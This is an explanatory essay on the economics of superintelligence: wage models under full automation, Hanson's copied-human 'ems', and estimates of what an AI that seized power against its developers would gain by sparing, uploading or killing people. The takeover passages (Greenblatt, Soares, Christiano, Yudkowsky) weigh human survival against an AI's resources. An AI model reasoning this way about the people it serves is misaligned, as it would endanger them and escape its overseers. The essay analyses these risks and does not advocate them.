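# Would an advanced AI have economic reasons to upload or augment people?

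## The question and the ideas it rests on

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at practically all intellectual work. No existing system fits that description, but writers on technology have argued since the 1980s about what would happen to people if one did. Part of that argument is economic. If machines could do every job better and more cheaply than a person, an AI in charge of the economy might copy human minds into computers, improve human bodies and brains, or spend its resources on something else and leave people as they are. The question is which of these it would have an economic reason to do.

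For example, a superintelligence might control most of the world's production, including the power stations, the chip factories and the robots that build more of both, while eight billion people are alive. Those people need land, a tolerable climate and food grown in sunlight. The AI's industry would compete with them for the land and sunlight, and its growth would threaten the climate. A machine economy that gives off more heat than the Earth can radiate into space will make the planet uninhabitable, according to the introduction to 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an interview with a researcher who studies the economics of advanced AI. So even an AI that ignored people and kept building would determine what happens to them.

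### What could happen to people

Most of the possibilities that writers discuss fall under six headings.

| Outcome | What it involves | Left behind? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Killed | People die while the AI seizes power, or later, when its industry overheats the planet or takes it apart | Yes |
| Left alone on Earth | The AI builds elsewhere or limits its building, and people keep a living planet | Yes |
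| Housed elsewhere | People live on in shelters or off Earth while industry takes over the planet | Yes |
| Stored as data | The AI scans people's brains and keeps the records without running them | Yes, until someone runs the record |
| Run as uploads | Computers run the scanned minds, which think, talk and perhaps work | No |
| Augmented | Living people get better bodies or brains | No |

People are "left behind" if they are kept out of the new economy and not improved. The phrase does not describe how well they fare, since it covers both a pleasant life on a preserved Earth and death on a boiling one. Some cases are hard to classify. For example, an upload that idles forever in a sealed simulation is no longer biological but has not joined the economy. The outcomes can also occur together, since an AI might house some people, scan others and let the rest die.

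In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt ranked three ways to preserve people by how much they would take from an AI that has seized power against its developers' intentions. Preserving the Earth takes the most, keeping people's bodies alive in shelters takes less, and keeping people only as uploads takes the least. He roughly estimates that preserving the Earth would take under a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, and uploads perhaps a trillionth. The main loss from keeping people physically alive comes from delay, because the AI has to hold back its industrial growth, probably by less than a month, while it makes arrangements for them. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the ordering deserves more trust than the numbers.

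What counts as being killed is a matter of judgement. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death only if the person did not agree to it and would not accept it on reflection. He also counts a change to someone's brain as a death if it is made without informed consent and leaves them an extremely different person. By this definition, an AI could kill everyone by augmenting them in this way.

### Uploads and augmentation

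An upload is a particular person's mind running on a computer. It is made by scanning the person's brain in detail and then using brain emulation, which means simulating the brain closely enough that the simulation behaves as the original did.

In the magazine Extropy (1994), the economist Robin Hanson described a method for uploading a person, which nobody can yet carry out. Researchers first learn to recognise small units of the brain, such as synapses or single cells, and build models that predict how each unit's state changes with the signals it receives. They then take one person's brain apart, record every unit with its state and connections, and run all the models together on a computer. If the models are good enough, the program responds to a question or an insult as that person would have. Hanson compared this to porting software to a new machine, which programmers can do without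 understanding the program if they understand the language it is written in.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, imagined a gentler route. A robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of a conscious patient's brain, writes a program that imitates that layer, and gives the patient a button that switches between the tissue and the program. Once the patient feels no difference, the surgeon makes the switch permanent, removes the dead layer and starts on the next. By the end the skull is empty and, in Moravec's account, the patient's thinking has never been interrupted.

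Unlike people with bodies, uploads can be copied, backed up, sent over a cable and run faster than a brain, either by their owners or by themselves. They could also hold ordinary jobs. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, pictured one in a virtual office with a virtual keyboard, answering emails for a real firm and paying its server bill out of its wages. An upload is only one kind of digital mind, though. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, compared it with AI that engineers build on computer-science principles, which may resemble a human psyche little or not at all. Such an AI may need much less computing power than an upload for the same result, because its designers can use any method that works, while an upload must reproduce the relevant detail of a brain that evolved for life in a body.

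Augmentation means raising a living person's abilities with drugs, genetic engineering, implants or a close link to an AI. Modest forms include Hanson's "cyborg" extras, such as software agents and stores of information that a person consults as if by memory. More extreme forms include what Sotala calls exocortices, implants that connect to the brain and gradually take over the work of its outer layer. Moravec called a genetically engineered superhuman "just a second-rate kind of robot", because it would still be made of protein and its neurons would switch less than a thousand times a second.

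No clear line separates augmentation from uploading. A person who replaces failing brain tissue with electronics, piece by piece, is augmented at first and eventually becomes something close to an upload.

### What a worker adds, and what a worker uses up

Marginal product is the extra output that one more unit of labour, capital or energy yields. If a bakery with nine bakers makes 400 loaves a day and a tenth baker brings it to 430, the tenth baker's marginal product is 30 loaves. In a competitive market, this sets the wage. An owner who pays more than 30 loaves' worth loses money on the hire, and one who pays much less will lose the baker to a rival. Marginal product depends on everything else in the bakery, so a twentieth baker sharing the same ovens might add almost nothing.

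The subsistence wage is the lowest pay on which a worker can stay alive. A person needs food, shelter and some medicine, while software needs only electricity and a rented computer, and doesn't take twenty years to raise. In Hanson's upload economy, as Sotala summarises the reasoning, it is profitable to keep copying a worker until the wage a copy can earn falls to the cost of maintaining its hardware. No law of economics keeps a person's marginal product above their subsistence wage, and if it falls below, they cannot live by working.

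The opportunity cost of using a resource is what someone gives up by not putting it to its best alternative use. For a field of wheat, that may be the houses that could stand there. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman says that a human brain runs on about 20 watts and a human body on about 100. If engineers ever match the efficiency of the brain, the power that goes into one human body could run five machine minds of comparable computing capacity. Shulman notes that such a mind would work all 8,760 hours of the year. At $100 an hour, a wage that millions of Americans exceed, it would earn nearly $900,000 a year. The opportunity cost of one person's 100 watts would then be over $4 million a year at today's prices, though so large a supply of skilled minds would change those prices.

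The same 100 watts can also look trivial. Eight billion bodies burn about 800 billion watts, which is less than a tenth of the energy civilisation now uses and about four millionths of the sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere. (Growing the food takes far more sunlight than the bodies burn, so people's true share of sunlight is higher.) Shulman estimates that the Earth could sustain about a million watts of industry per person, and a body uses one ten-thousandth of that. Whether people seem to use a lot of energy or a little depends on whether one counts what their share could produce or how small a share it is. Much of the disagreement about what an AI would do is about which of these it would care about.

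### Three motives

An AI might keep, copy or improve people because it profits from their work, because someone else pays it to, or because it wants them to live. Writers on the subject often shift between these reasons, even though a good argument for one can give no support to another.

An AI profits from the work of a person, upload or augmented human only if they produce more for it than the energy and matter they use would produce in the best other use. If they do, the AI has reason to make people as productive as it can, which may well mean uploading or augmenting them. Hanson thought there would be "big money to be made" in funding uploads, but he assumed that nobody had yet managed to write software with human-level intelligence, which would no longer be true if a superintelligence existed.

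Outside payment is a reward that the AI expects from some other agent for keeping people alive or stored. Greenblatt lists aliens whom the AI might meet as it spreads through space, and also parties to "acausal trade", a bargain between agents who can never communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other would do in return. What happens to people depends on what the payer wants, and their productivity doesn't matter. If the payer only wants a record of each brain, the payment gives the AI no reason to run anyone as an upload. People who own land or shares might also try to pay for their own upgrade, in which case the AI would want their property rather than their skills.

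Goodwill is any preference of the AI's own, however slight, for existing people to live and do well. Nate Soares, a prominent pessimist about AI, illustrated it with horses in *But why would the AI kill us?*. The horse population fell steeply after cars arrived, and some people keep the remaining horses because they like having them around, not for economic reasons.

Goodwill is not an economic reason in the strict sense. An economic reason is an expectation of gain, and an AI that shelters people out of goodwill expects to end up with fewer resources than if it had not. The amount of resources required still matters a great deal, because it determines whether the AI acts on its goodwill. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for human survival will do so if survival requires a trillionth, but not if it requires a thousandth. If an AI has no preference about people at all,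 giving up even a trillionth is a pure loss, so a small requirement does not give it a reason to shelter them.

Even a real preference may lead to no spending. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gave the example of a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, and who therefore buys only peaches rather than filling one per cent of the larder with apples. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant being willing to give up a little when an actual decision comes up, and that a preference would not qualify if the value of gaining another galaxy always outweighed it. They disagreed about which kind of preference an advanced AI would be likely to have, which is a question about AI psychology that economics cannot settle.

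### How the question arose

At first the worry was that people would miss out. Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, from which he adapted *After Life*, described the disappointment of living for ages only to stare stupidly at brilliant machines, and proposed transferring minds into computers as a way to join them. He soon became less sure that this would be enough. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) imagined uploaded people competing with AIs in a free market and concluded that they would "likely fare poorly", lumbering about in simulated bodies and under heavy pressure to replace their own mental parts until little of the human remained. Hanson's 1994 article applied labour economics to the subject, assuming that uploads arrive before AI. The present dispute took shape in 2023, once the prospect of AI coming first had become hard to ignore, and it concerns the more basic question of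 whether an AI indifferent to people would spare them. Soares said no, since it could put their matter and energy to other uses. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied beneath the post that killing everyone would gain an AI perhaps a billionth to a trillionth more resources, so even a tiny preference either way would outweigh the gain. In 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the argument that sparing people would take so little in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He calculated that leaving a gap for the Earth in a shell of solar collectors around the Sun would lose an AI about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's energy, and argued that it would refuse, just as a man with $170 billion would refuse a request for $77.

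Greenblatt estimates in his notes that an AI takeover would carry about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction and would kill around half of all people in expectation. John Clark Levin has since replied that he expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, partly because people would fight back rather than wait for industry to overrun them. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, uses older economic theories of rulers and their subjects to argue that even a superintelligence that cares only for its own gain may have reason to limit what it takes from people. If people can flee to a rival AI, competition restrains it. An AI with no rivals has a stake in humanity's output, so it does better to tax people than to ruin them. An AI with no long-term stake may still prefer trade to theft, because people can withhold what they have yet to produce. Thompson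 finds that people fare worse in each successive case. All three cases assume that people still produce something the AI wants.

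## What cheap machine minds do to the price of human work and human life

The wages people could earn measure how much they would still add to the economy. If machines could do every job, human wages would rise under some assumptions, but they could also fall below the cost of keeping a person alive. Economists disagree about which is more likely, though they mostly agree on the factors that would determine the outcome.

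### How machine workers could lower wages

A short argument for falling wages comes from Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means technology that can replace human workers in every task, and starts from a textbook formula for an economy's output:

Y = A·L^a·K^b

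Y is output, L is labour, K is capital (factories, roads, tools) and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b measure how strongly output responds to each input. If a is 0.6, one per cent more labour yields about 0.6 per cent more output. The wage equals labour's marginal product, which is the derivative of Y with respect to L:

wage = a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b

Because a is less than 1, the exponent on L is negative, so more labour lowers the wage unless capital or technology grows too. An AGI that can do any job adds to L just as another person would.

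Barnett doesn't give values for the exponents. If, for example, a is 0.6 and b is 0.3, land accounts for the remaining 0.1. With these values, if machines multiply the labour force by 100 while capital stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by 100^(−0.4), or about 0.16. Someone who earned $30 an hour would then earn less than $5. If capital also grows 100-fold, the factor is 100^(−0.1), or about 0.63, and the same person would earn about $19. Technology would have to improve about 1.6-fold to bring the wage back to $30.

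In the second case every worker has as many tools as before, and the wage falls only because each has a hundredth of the land. Barnett points out that if someone could duplicate the whole Earth, land included, output would exactly double and wages would stay the same. The argument therefore holds only if there is some essential input that investment cannot expand. Land and energy are his main candidates in the long run. In the short run, ordinary capital could also be the limiting input, since the world's computing power doubles every few years while doubling the American railway network would be a huge job.

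Barnett is fairly optimistic about the early years, though. AGIs could build infrastructure and do research as well as fill jobs, so capital and technology would grow along with labor. Innovation has outpaced population growth since the Industrial Revolution, and wages have risen as a result. He also expects some people to prefer human workers, some laws to protect them, and many firms to distrust AI managers at first.

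His pessimism about the long run rests on physical limits. Productivity growth of just one per cent a year would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Growth in A must therefore stop eventually, while the number of AGIs could keep rising. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could fall only so far before workers starved, which made the survivors scarcer and better paid. If AGIs can replace people, the labour force keeps growing as long as the wage covers an AGI's energy, even if it no longer covers a person's food.

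Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are guesses informed by the argument, not results of the formula. Much of the current debate about AI and jobs is about timing. In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil traces part of it to disagreement about how fast AI will progress and how much practical barriers will slow its adoption. Those questions affect the 20-year figure more than the 100-year one. They matter little once a superintelligence exists, since by definition it can do the work.

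### When wages would rise instead

The economist Philip Trammell set out the conditions that determine whether full automation lowers wages. The outcome depends mostly on how much output changes when labour and capital both double, and on whether machines are perfect replacements for people or only good ones.

| If labour and capital both double, output... | Machines are good but imperfect replacements | Machines are perfect replacements |
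| --- | --- | --- |
| less than doubles | Wages could rise or fall | Wages fall |
| exactly doubles | Wages rise | Wages could rise or fall |
| more than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

If machines replace human workers only imperfectly, wages can rise, because people still offer something slightly different, which becomes more valuable as everything else becomes plentiful. Barnett's argument belongs to the case where wages fall. In comments on Trammell's post, Barnett agreed about the conditions and said he found them fairly plausible.

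Limited land may hold output back less than the example above suggests. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of the economic models, report that natural resources receive less than five per cent of income today. If land's exponent in the example were 0.05 instead of 0.1, a 100-fold expansion of labour and capital would leave wages at 79 per cent of their old level. They also note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. Trammell therefore thinks it reasonable to ignore the limit as long as the economy is not too far from its present state, though a superintelligence's economy might be very far from it.

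Wages can also fall without a shortage of land. Suppose a company can spend its money on forklifts for human drivers or on robots that need no driver. As robots improve, each dollar spent on them earns more, so the company buys fewer forklifts and its remaining human staff have less to work with. In Trammell's version of this model, wages fall towards zero if only the robots improve, but they don't fall if the technology that helps human workers improves quickly enough. In Trammell and Korinek's version, if capital earns a third of income in the part of the economy that employs people, that technology must improve at least half as fast as the robots.

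Trammell and Korinek find that once machines can replace labour, it is typically efficient to improve only the machines if improving people costs the same. An AI looking for profit would therefore have reason to augment people only if doing so were unusually cheap or effective.

### Wages and the price of a machine

Machines have usually raised wages, so a theory that predicts falling wages has to explain why they rose before. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) does this by ranking jobs from those computers do best, relative to people, to those they do worst. Doing one job better makes other jobs more valuable, so a computer that takes over a firm's bookkeeping makes its human salespeople worth more. While computers do few jobs, this effect dominates and wages rise. As computers get cheaper, they take over jobs further down the ranking, until people have few left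 to move into. After that, employers won't pay a person much more than the cost of a machine that does the same work.

Hanson assumed that computer prices halve every two years. Wages falling at that rate would drop from $100 an hour to about $3 in ten years, while the economy would double every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Suppose jobs are ranked by people's advantage over computers, and that advantage is three times greater three-quarters of the way up the ranking than a quarter of the way up. Computers could then go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three-quarters in four years, provided that output per person grew by 22 per cent a year. Hanson also cited a projection in which the economy would start doubling every year or two around 2025. That has not happened, but the wage model doesn't depend on the date.

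A newer model, in Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), has a milder result. It divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, growing food and advancing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work (called "accessory" in the July 2025 draft), which perhaps includes crafts, hospitality and literature, can stay the same size without holding back growth. Restrepo shows that as computing power grows, machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, because any part that only people did would stop the economy growing. People may still do some of it alongside the machines, and some supplementary work may remain entirely theirs.

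At that point, a worker's wage equals the value of the computing power they save. If replacing a translator takes a certain number of calculations per second, the translator earns what those calculations would produce elsewhere. People in accessory jobs earn less than the cost of replacing them, since otherwise someone would automate the job. Wages stop growing while the economy continues to grow, so labour's share of income approaches zero.

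Restrepo's figures for computing power indicate how small that share could become. He estimates that the brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, though elsewhere he starts the range at 10^15. Citing an estimate from 2023, he puts all of today's computers together at 10^21, which would equal between a thousand and a million brains. He says the total might reach 10^54 in the long run. Eight billion brains at the highest estimate would then supply less than one part in 10^26 of all computation. If replacing someone takes as much computation as their brain performs, pay also depends on the brain estimate, and a worker who would earn $1,000 an hour at the top of the range would earn $1 at the bottom.

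Hanson and Restrepo agree that the cost of a machine sets the wage, but they differ about what happens to that cost. Hanson assumes that computers keep getting cheaper and that each addition to the economy yields less than the last. In Restrepo's model, there is always another equally productive use for computing power, so its value stops falling and wages settle at a fixed level.

Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Otherwise, a group of workers could move to a zone without AGI, produce what they used to, and be better off. This argument only works if people and computers are the only scarce inputs. The workers would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges this, though he expects AGI to expand the supply of both. Even if total wages don't fall, workers in some occupations could lose heavily while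 others gain.

### A fraction of a cent an hour

Energy use gives a more extreme estimate of what a machine worker might cost. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 20 watts a human brain uses would cost about a third of a cent an hour. The introduction to Shulman's interview with 80,000 Hours describes a world in which one cent of electricity buys medical advice or scientific research that would cost hundreds of dollars today. This seems to imply that a doctor's wage would also fall to a fraction of a cent.

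Trammell thinks this reasoning leaves out the effect on electricity prices. If a kilowatt-hour could do thousands of dollars' worth of work, everyone would want more electricity and its price would rise. The owners of power stations would become very rich, and the doctor's wage might not fall at all. The third of a cent is therefore the price before demand for energy rises, and a poor guide to the price afterward.

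The machine itself also costs money. Shulman says a chip costing tens of thousands of dollars can perform about as many calculations as a brain, and today's chips draw hundreds of watts. Until hardware gets much cheaper and more efficient, a machine's work will cost much more than 20 watts of electricity.

### How good is the optimists' case?

The strongest reason for optimism is growth in technology, A. Shulman estimates that the Earth could support about 50,000 machine minds per person, each with the computing capacity of a brain. If labour and capital both grew 50,000-fold, the exponents used above would leave wages at about a third of their present level, and a threefold improvement in technology would make up the loss. That is a modest improvement for an economy with 50,000 times as many researchers. If capital did not grow, technology would have to improve about 76-fold, but machines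 that can do every job can also build factories. So the price of human work, measured in manufactured goods and services, could easily rise for a long time.

In a reply to Barnett, Roots of Progress, a newsletter about technological progress, argues that he should count AI as capital rather than labour because it is a tool that people invest in, and that more capital raises wages. Power looms replaced weavers, yet average wages rose over the industrial era. The newsletter expects people to move into management, with writers becoming editors of AI staff and engineers leading AI teams, and eventually to act as a board of directors for the whole economy.

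Calling robots capital matters less than the reply suggests, since Trammell does so throughout and wages still fall in some of his models. The effect on wages depends on whether a machine needs a person to work with it. A loom needed an operator, but an AI that can edit, manage and run companies doesn't. The members of the board of directors would get their power and income from ownership, not wages. The reply also assumes that AI has not taken over, so it doesn't cover what people would earn if an AI were in charge.

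Another optimistic essay, *AGI will not make labor worthless*, relies partly on comparative advantage, the principle that even a producer who is worse at everything has something to trade. The essay acknowledges that this guarantees people work, but not that the work will pay enough to feed them. Its more substantial argument is that people will own the AIs and spend some of their new income on goods and services from other people.

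If people or other owners keep spending a fixed share of all income on services that only humans can provide, human wages rise with the economy. In Hanson's model, a share of five per cent is enough, and it lengthens the economy's doubling time only from 18 months to 27. Trammell and Korinek suggest childcare, sport, the arts and religious services as examples, and note that total spending on horses has never approached zero despite the car. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect pay for measurable work to fall towards the cost of computing. They think that status, human connection and the checking of AI output will keep their value.

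Shulman doubts that services provided by people would remain popular. A robot nanny could be awake at all hours, never lose its temper, draw on experience with millions of children and give expert medical care in an emergency. He also argues that if incomes are roughly equal, parents have to work about an hour to pay for an hour of human childcare. Few people would spend all day looking after another family's children so that a person, rather than a better robot, could look after their own. Restrepo similarly suggests that enough computing power might compensate for whatever a machine therapist lacks in human warmth.

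These objections are weaker for sport or live music, where part of what the audience wants is a human performer. But human performers still need customers. If people own much of the economy, they can buy one another's services. If a superintelligence owns nearly all of it and doesn't value human company, almost no one is left to pay for those services, and the five per cent in Hanson's model becomes zero. Work checking the output of AI also depends on human owners, who value it because they want to stay in control. It has no such value to an AI that is already in control.

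### The price of staying alive

Whether people can live on their wages depends on the price of their work and the price of food, health care and housing. Cheap machine labour would push both down. Machines could diagnose illnesses, build houses and run farms for much less than people charge today. A wage of $5 an hour would be no hardship if a month's rent, food and medicine cost $50.

Workers can still pay for the labour part of their living costs when wages fall. Suppose providing everything a person needs for a day takes two hours of work, by a human or a machine, and an hour of human work is as good as an hour of machine work. Two hours' wages will then always pay for that work, however low wages go, because the price of the work is the wage. The danger is that wages could fall too low to pay for the land and energy a person also needs.

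Barnett mentions that AGIs could bid up the price of land until people could no longer afford food. His formula shows how fast this might happen. If W is the amount of land and c its exponent, the wage is a·Y/L and the rent on a unit of land is c·Y/W. Dividing one by the other gives the amount of land that a worker's wage can rent:

wage ÷ rent = (a/c)·(W/L)

Technology and capital drop out of the ratio of wages to rents because they raise both by the same proportion. If machines multiply the labour force by 50,000, a worker's wage rents one fifty-thousandth as much land as before, even if it buys more manufactured goods than ever. This is a serious problem for the argument from growth in A. Better technology helps people afford land-intensive goods only if it reduces the land those goods require, for example by raising crop yields. Industry in space would also help, by adding to W.

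The human body limits how far such savings can go. Suppose that machine minds match the brain's 20 watts and that hardware becomes so cheap that electricity is their only cost. Competition would then push the pay for an hour's work down to the price of 20 watt-hours. A person who works as well as the machine for eight hours a day would earn the price of 160 watt-hours, about a fifteenth of the 2,400 or so that their body burns daily. This fraction doesn't depend on the price of energy, which changes their pay and their costs in the same proportion.

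That is an extreme case, and it may not happen soon. If chips and maintenance cost 14 times as much as the electricity, the worker could only just pay for the energy their body burns, although food takes much more energy to produce than it contains. Better augmentation would also help, since someone who did fifteen times the machine's work in the same hours would break even. But uploading would remove the body's costs, which is why some writers expect economic pressure to favour it.

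The cost of living will probably fall at first, because machine labour will make medicine, building and farming cheaper while land and energy remain plentiful. People on modest wages may then live very well. Later, if the machine economy fills the Earth, the land and energy a person needs would probably cost more than a human worker can earn. Barnett stresses that people need not starve even then, because they might live on investments, welfare or charity.

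### Why anyone would still invest in people

Governments and firms spend heavily on making people healthier and more skilled, partly because it pays. For example, a government might spend $150,000 on a child's schooling, which raises the child's later earnings by $20,000 a year for 40 years. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, the government would get back $240,000, ignoring interest. If wages and the gain from schooling fell to 63 per cent of their old level, it would get back about $151,000 and barely break even. If they fell to 16 per cent, it would get back about $38,000 and lose most of what it spent.

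Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named this worry in their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, after the "resource curse", the tendency of some governments funded by oil revenue to neglect citizens whose taxes they don't need. A government funded by the output of AI would be in a similar position, and so would a firm that no longer needed healthy, well-trained staff.

Catalini and colleagues describe how this could begin in firms well before machines can do everything. Junior employees become experts by doing routine work, so a firm that automates that work saves money now but trains fewer future experts. Senior employees have reason to record what they know, and those records help train the AI that replaces them.

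The resource curse is only a tendency, however. Norway has a great deal of oil and still educates its citizens well. Governments also pay for the health care of retired people who will never repay it in taxes, because those people vote and their families care about them. Cheaper machine labour would also reduce the cost of schools and hospitals for a government that wanted to look after its citizens.

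A reader of Trammell's post worried that if most income went to the owners of capital, they would gain political power and the welfare state would suffer. Trammell replied that full automation might instead lead to more redistribution. One argument for tolerating inequality today is that high taxes can discourage productive people from working, but taxing robots' output would not make them produce less. Trammell added that politics was not his field. His argument explains why redistribution would do less damage, but it doesn't explain why the people or machines in charge would want it.

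Another reply is that the market price of someone's work doesn't measure the person's worth. A wage can fall just because there are more workers. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, points out that an abundant digital good can be immensely useful even when its price is close to zero. She treats prices as partial evidence of value, and proposes judging policies and institutions by what they add to people's lasting ability to live well. By that standard, teaching a child can be worthwhile even if the child will never earn a salary. Ruan also distinguishes the loss of paid tasks from the loss of the roles that come with them, since work gives people status, company and bargaining power as well as money.

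This is a good answer to anyone who concludes from low wages that people no longer matter, but it has less force as a prediction. A firm that cares only about profit, or an AI that is indifferent to people, responds to what people produce for it and has no reason to act on their worth by Ruan's standard. Until now, workers have not had to rely on others recognising their worth, because they could refuse to work. Restrepo observes that if half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse. After full automation, he says, nobody would miss them, and a strike would achieve nothing.

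## The view that copied humans would be the cheap workers

Robin Hanson has argued since 1994 that the machines that replace workers might be copies of people. His method of uploading doesn't require anyone to understand how the whole brain works, so he thinks it may arrive before human-level AI. If it does, the cheapest way to get a skilled digital worker will be to scan a skilled person, so firms will have a profit motive to upload people.

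Hanson first made the argument in "If Uploads Come First", an article for Extropy. More than twenty years later, *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) expanded it into a description of an imagined society of "ems", his word for uploads, covering topics from cooling pipes to marriage. The economic argument is much the same in both.

### One scan, any number of workers

Hanson's example in Extropy is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would have her skills and memories but none of her possessions, so she considers whether its life would be worth living on a contract lawyer's pay. If the wage is well above the least she would accept, the copy could even borrow the price of its computer and repay the loan from its earnings. In that case she agrees, and she keeps agreeing to more copies until the wage drops to her minimum.

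Most uploads might refuse such offers, but copies of the few who accept can supply the whole market. The wage for contract lawyers then falls to roughly the lowest that any capable upload will take. There are more contract lawyers than before, a large fraction of them copies of the same woman, and many of the original lawyers are out of work. The same happens in other trades, because an upload can borrow money to learn a new job if the wage covers the cost of learning it.

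Copies of an upload can start work at once, so their numbers can grow as fast as factories can build computers for them.

Hanson later described the resulting wage in an interview, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* In symbols, his description comes to:

wage = H + T/N + P

H is the cost of renting and running one upload's hardware. T is the cost of training an upload for the job, and N is the number of copies that share the training. P is the extra pay needed to get two productive uploads to compete for that type of job. Two are needed because a single suitable upload could demand nearly as much as a human charges. Once another is willing to make copies, each can undercut the other.

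Suppose that hardware costs $10,000 a year, that training a lawyer costs $500,000, that each copy works for ten years, and that the extra pay is $2,000 a year. (These numbers are invented, and they ignore interest.)

| Yearly cost of one copy | 10 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Share of training | $5,000 | $0.05 |
| Extra pay | $2,000 | $2,000 |
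| Wage | $17,000 | $12,000.05 |

When a trained upload is copied a million times, the cost of training per copy is almost nothing, so an uploaded lawyer earns about the same wage as an upload who needed no training.

The formula leaves out the cost of the scan, which the copies could share in the same way. A $10 million scan would add $100,000 a year to the cost of each of ten copies, but only $1 a year to that of each of a million. Nobody would pay for a scan to fill ten ordinary jobs, but its price would hardly matter if the copies filled a million.

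Profits would be largest at the start. If human lawyers still charge $100,000 a year, a firm that runs 1,000 copies at the costs above would make about $87 million a year by charging the same. Rivals would then scan people of their own and push the price down. Hanson expects some families of copies to limit their numbers, or to charge well above the cost of one more copy, as software companies do to recover development costs. But once 1,000 people have become uploads and researchers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, he expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the hardware cost. He thinks only strong worldwide limits on copying could prevent this, because business would move to wherever the rules were loosest.

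### The few people worth copying

If people could be uploaded, a company that needed a thousand excellent programmers could run a thousand copies of the best one. The second-best programmer might then have no job, because a copy of either would need the same hardware and there would be little reason to run the worse one.

Very few people would therefore be profitable to scan. In 1994 Hanson thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all jobs. In the book, most wages go to copies of about 1,000 people, or one in eight million of those alive today. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he said that most uploads would be copies of "the best few hundred humans". He compares them to Olympic gold medallists and heads of state. A firm choosing whom to scan might pass over even an excellent engineer or doctor.

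The first scans would destroy the brain, and Hanson expects them to be of people at the peak of their careers, whose uploads could start earning immediately. Later scans would more often be of young people, who can learn more. Early uploads might keep their lead, since they would have more experience and employers would already know how well they worked.

Scarcity would no longer make a skill valuable. In a passage of the book that the economist Bryan Caplan picked out for Econlib, Hanson explains that copying makes the most talented workers as plentiful as any others, so pay varies with the cost of training but not much with talent. Employers now economise on lawyers because lawyers cost more than janitors, but they would then hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

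Willingness to be copied matters as well as ability. An investor who lends money to a new copy wants it to repay the loan, so Hanson expects investors to look for capable people who will work for very little and still value being alive. Such people might be rare, but copying one would be enough to start a population of millions.

### Everyone else retires

Hanson expects biological humans to lose their jobs quickly. People and ordinary machines are so different that each can be better at many things, but an upload is a close substitute for a person. He told MIT IDE that if uploads are much better at some jobs, they are probably better at nearly all of them. Janitors might keep their jobs longer than programmers, because early uploads would lack good bodies.

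But humans would start the upload era owning all the land, companies and patents, and Hanson expects them to live on these assets as retired people do now. Their share of the world's wealth would fall while the total grew very fast. He uses an estimate that the economy would double about once a month. If investments grew at the same rate, $10,000 would become about $41 million in a year. Uploads would leave most of the Earth outside a few dense, hot cities to humans, at least for a while.

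This doesn't help people who own nothing. Hanson told io9 that such people might or might not get charity from others, and that charity from uploads might consist mainly of offers to turn them into uploads too. Goodwill might therefore lead to more people being scanned than firms would pay for. People could avoid relying on charity by diversifying early, as Hanson's 1994 article advises, for example by selling a fraction of their future wages for shares.

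In a list of objections for Econlib (2016), Caplan thinks that Hanson makes this future sound worse for biological humans than it would be. Hanson calls them marginal, but Caplan replies that they would own most of the economy, and that rich shareholders are not marginal just because their employees do the work. Caplan doesn't believe Hanson's growth estimate. He expects planning laws, scarce natural resources and jobs that still need slow humans to limit growth, and says he would be amazed if uploads even doubled today's rate. At that rate, savings would take seven or eight years to double. People who already had plenty would still do well, but someone with $10,000 couldn't retire on it.

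A bigger worry is that the uploads might take everything. Hanson answers that societies rarely rob their pensioners, partly because doing so would undermine the laws and financial system that everyone else relies on. Retired uploads would be slow and vulnerable too, so they would have reason to defend the property of slow people. He also recommends letting uploads live and trade among humans, because he thinks violence is more common between groups kept apart.

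Caplan replies that uploads would think so fast that thousands of years of their history would pass in one human year. Even if each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, he calculates, the chance over a year, or about a hundred generations, would be around 40 per cent. The figure assumes that every generation poses the same independent risk, which may be too pessimistic, since institutions that survive the first fifty generations may be unusually sturdy. Even so, peace between workers and pensioners over a few human generations is weak evidence about what would happen over a hundred. Caplan isn't very worried, because he expects employers to copy only docile people.

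### Short lives and hard work

An upload uses hardware for every hour it runs, including when it is asleep or relaxing. A copy that works for eight hours and then ends needs a third as much hardware per hour of work as one that also rests for sixteen. In the example above, this would cut the hardware cost of a year's work from $10,000 to about $3,300. Hanson calls these short-lived copies "spurs" and expects them to do most of the work, often in tasks that feel about an hour long. But whatever a spur learns on the job is lost when it ends.

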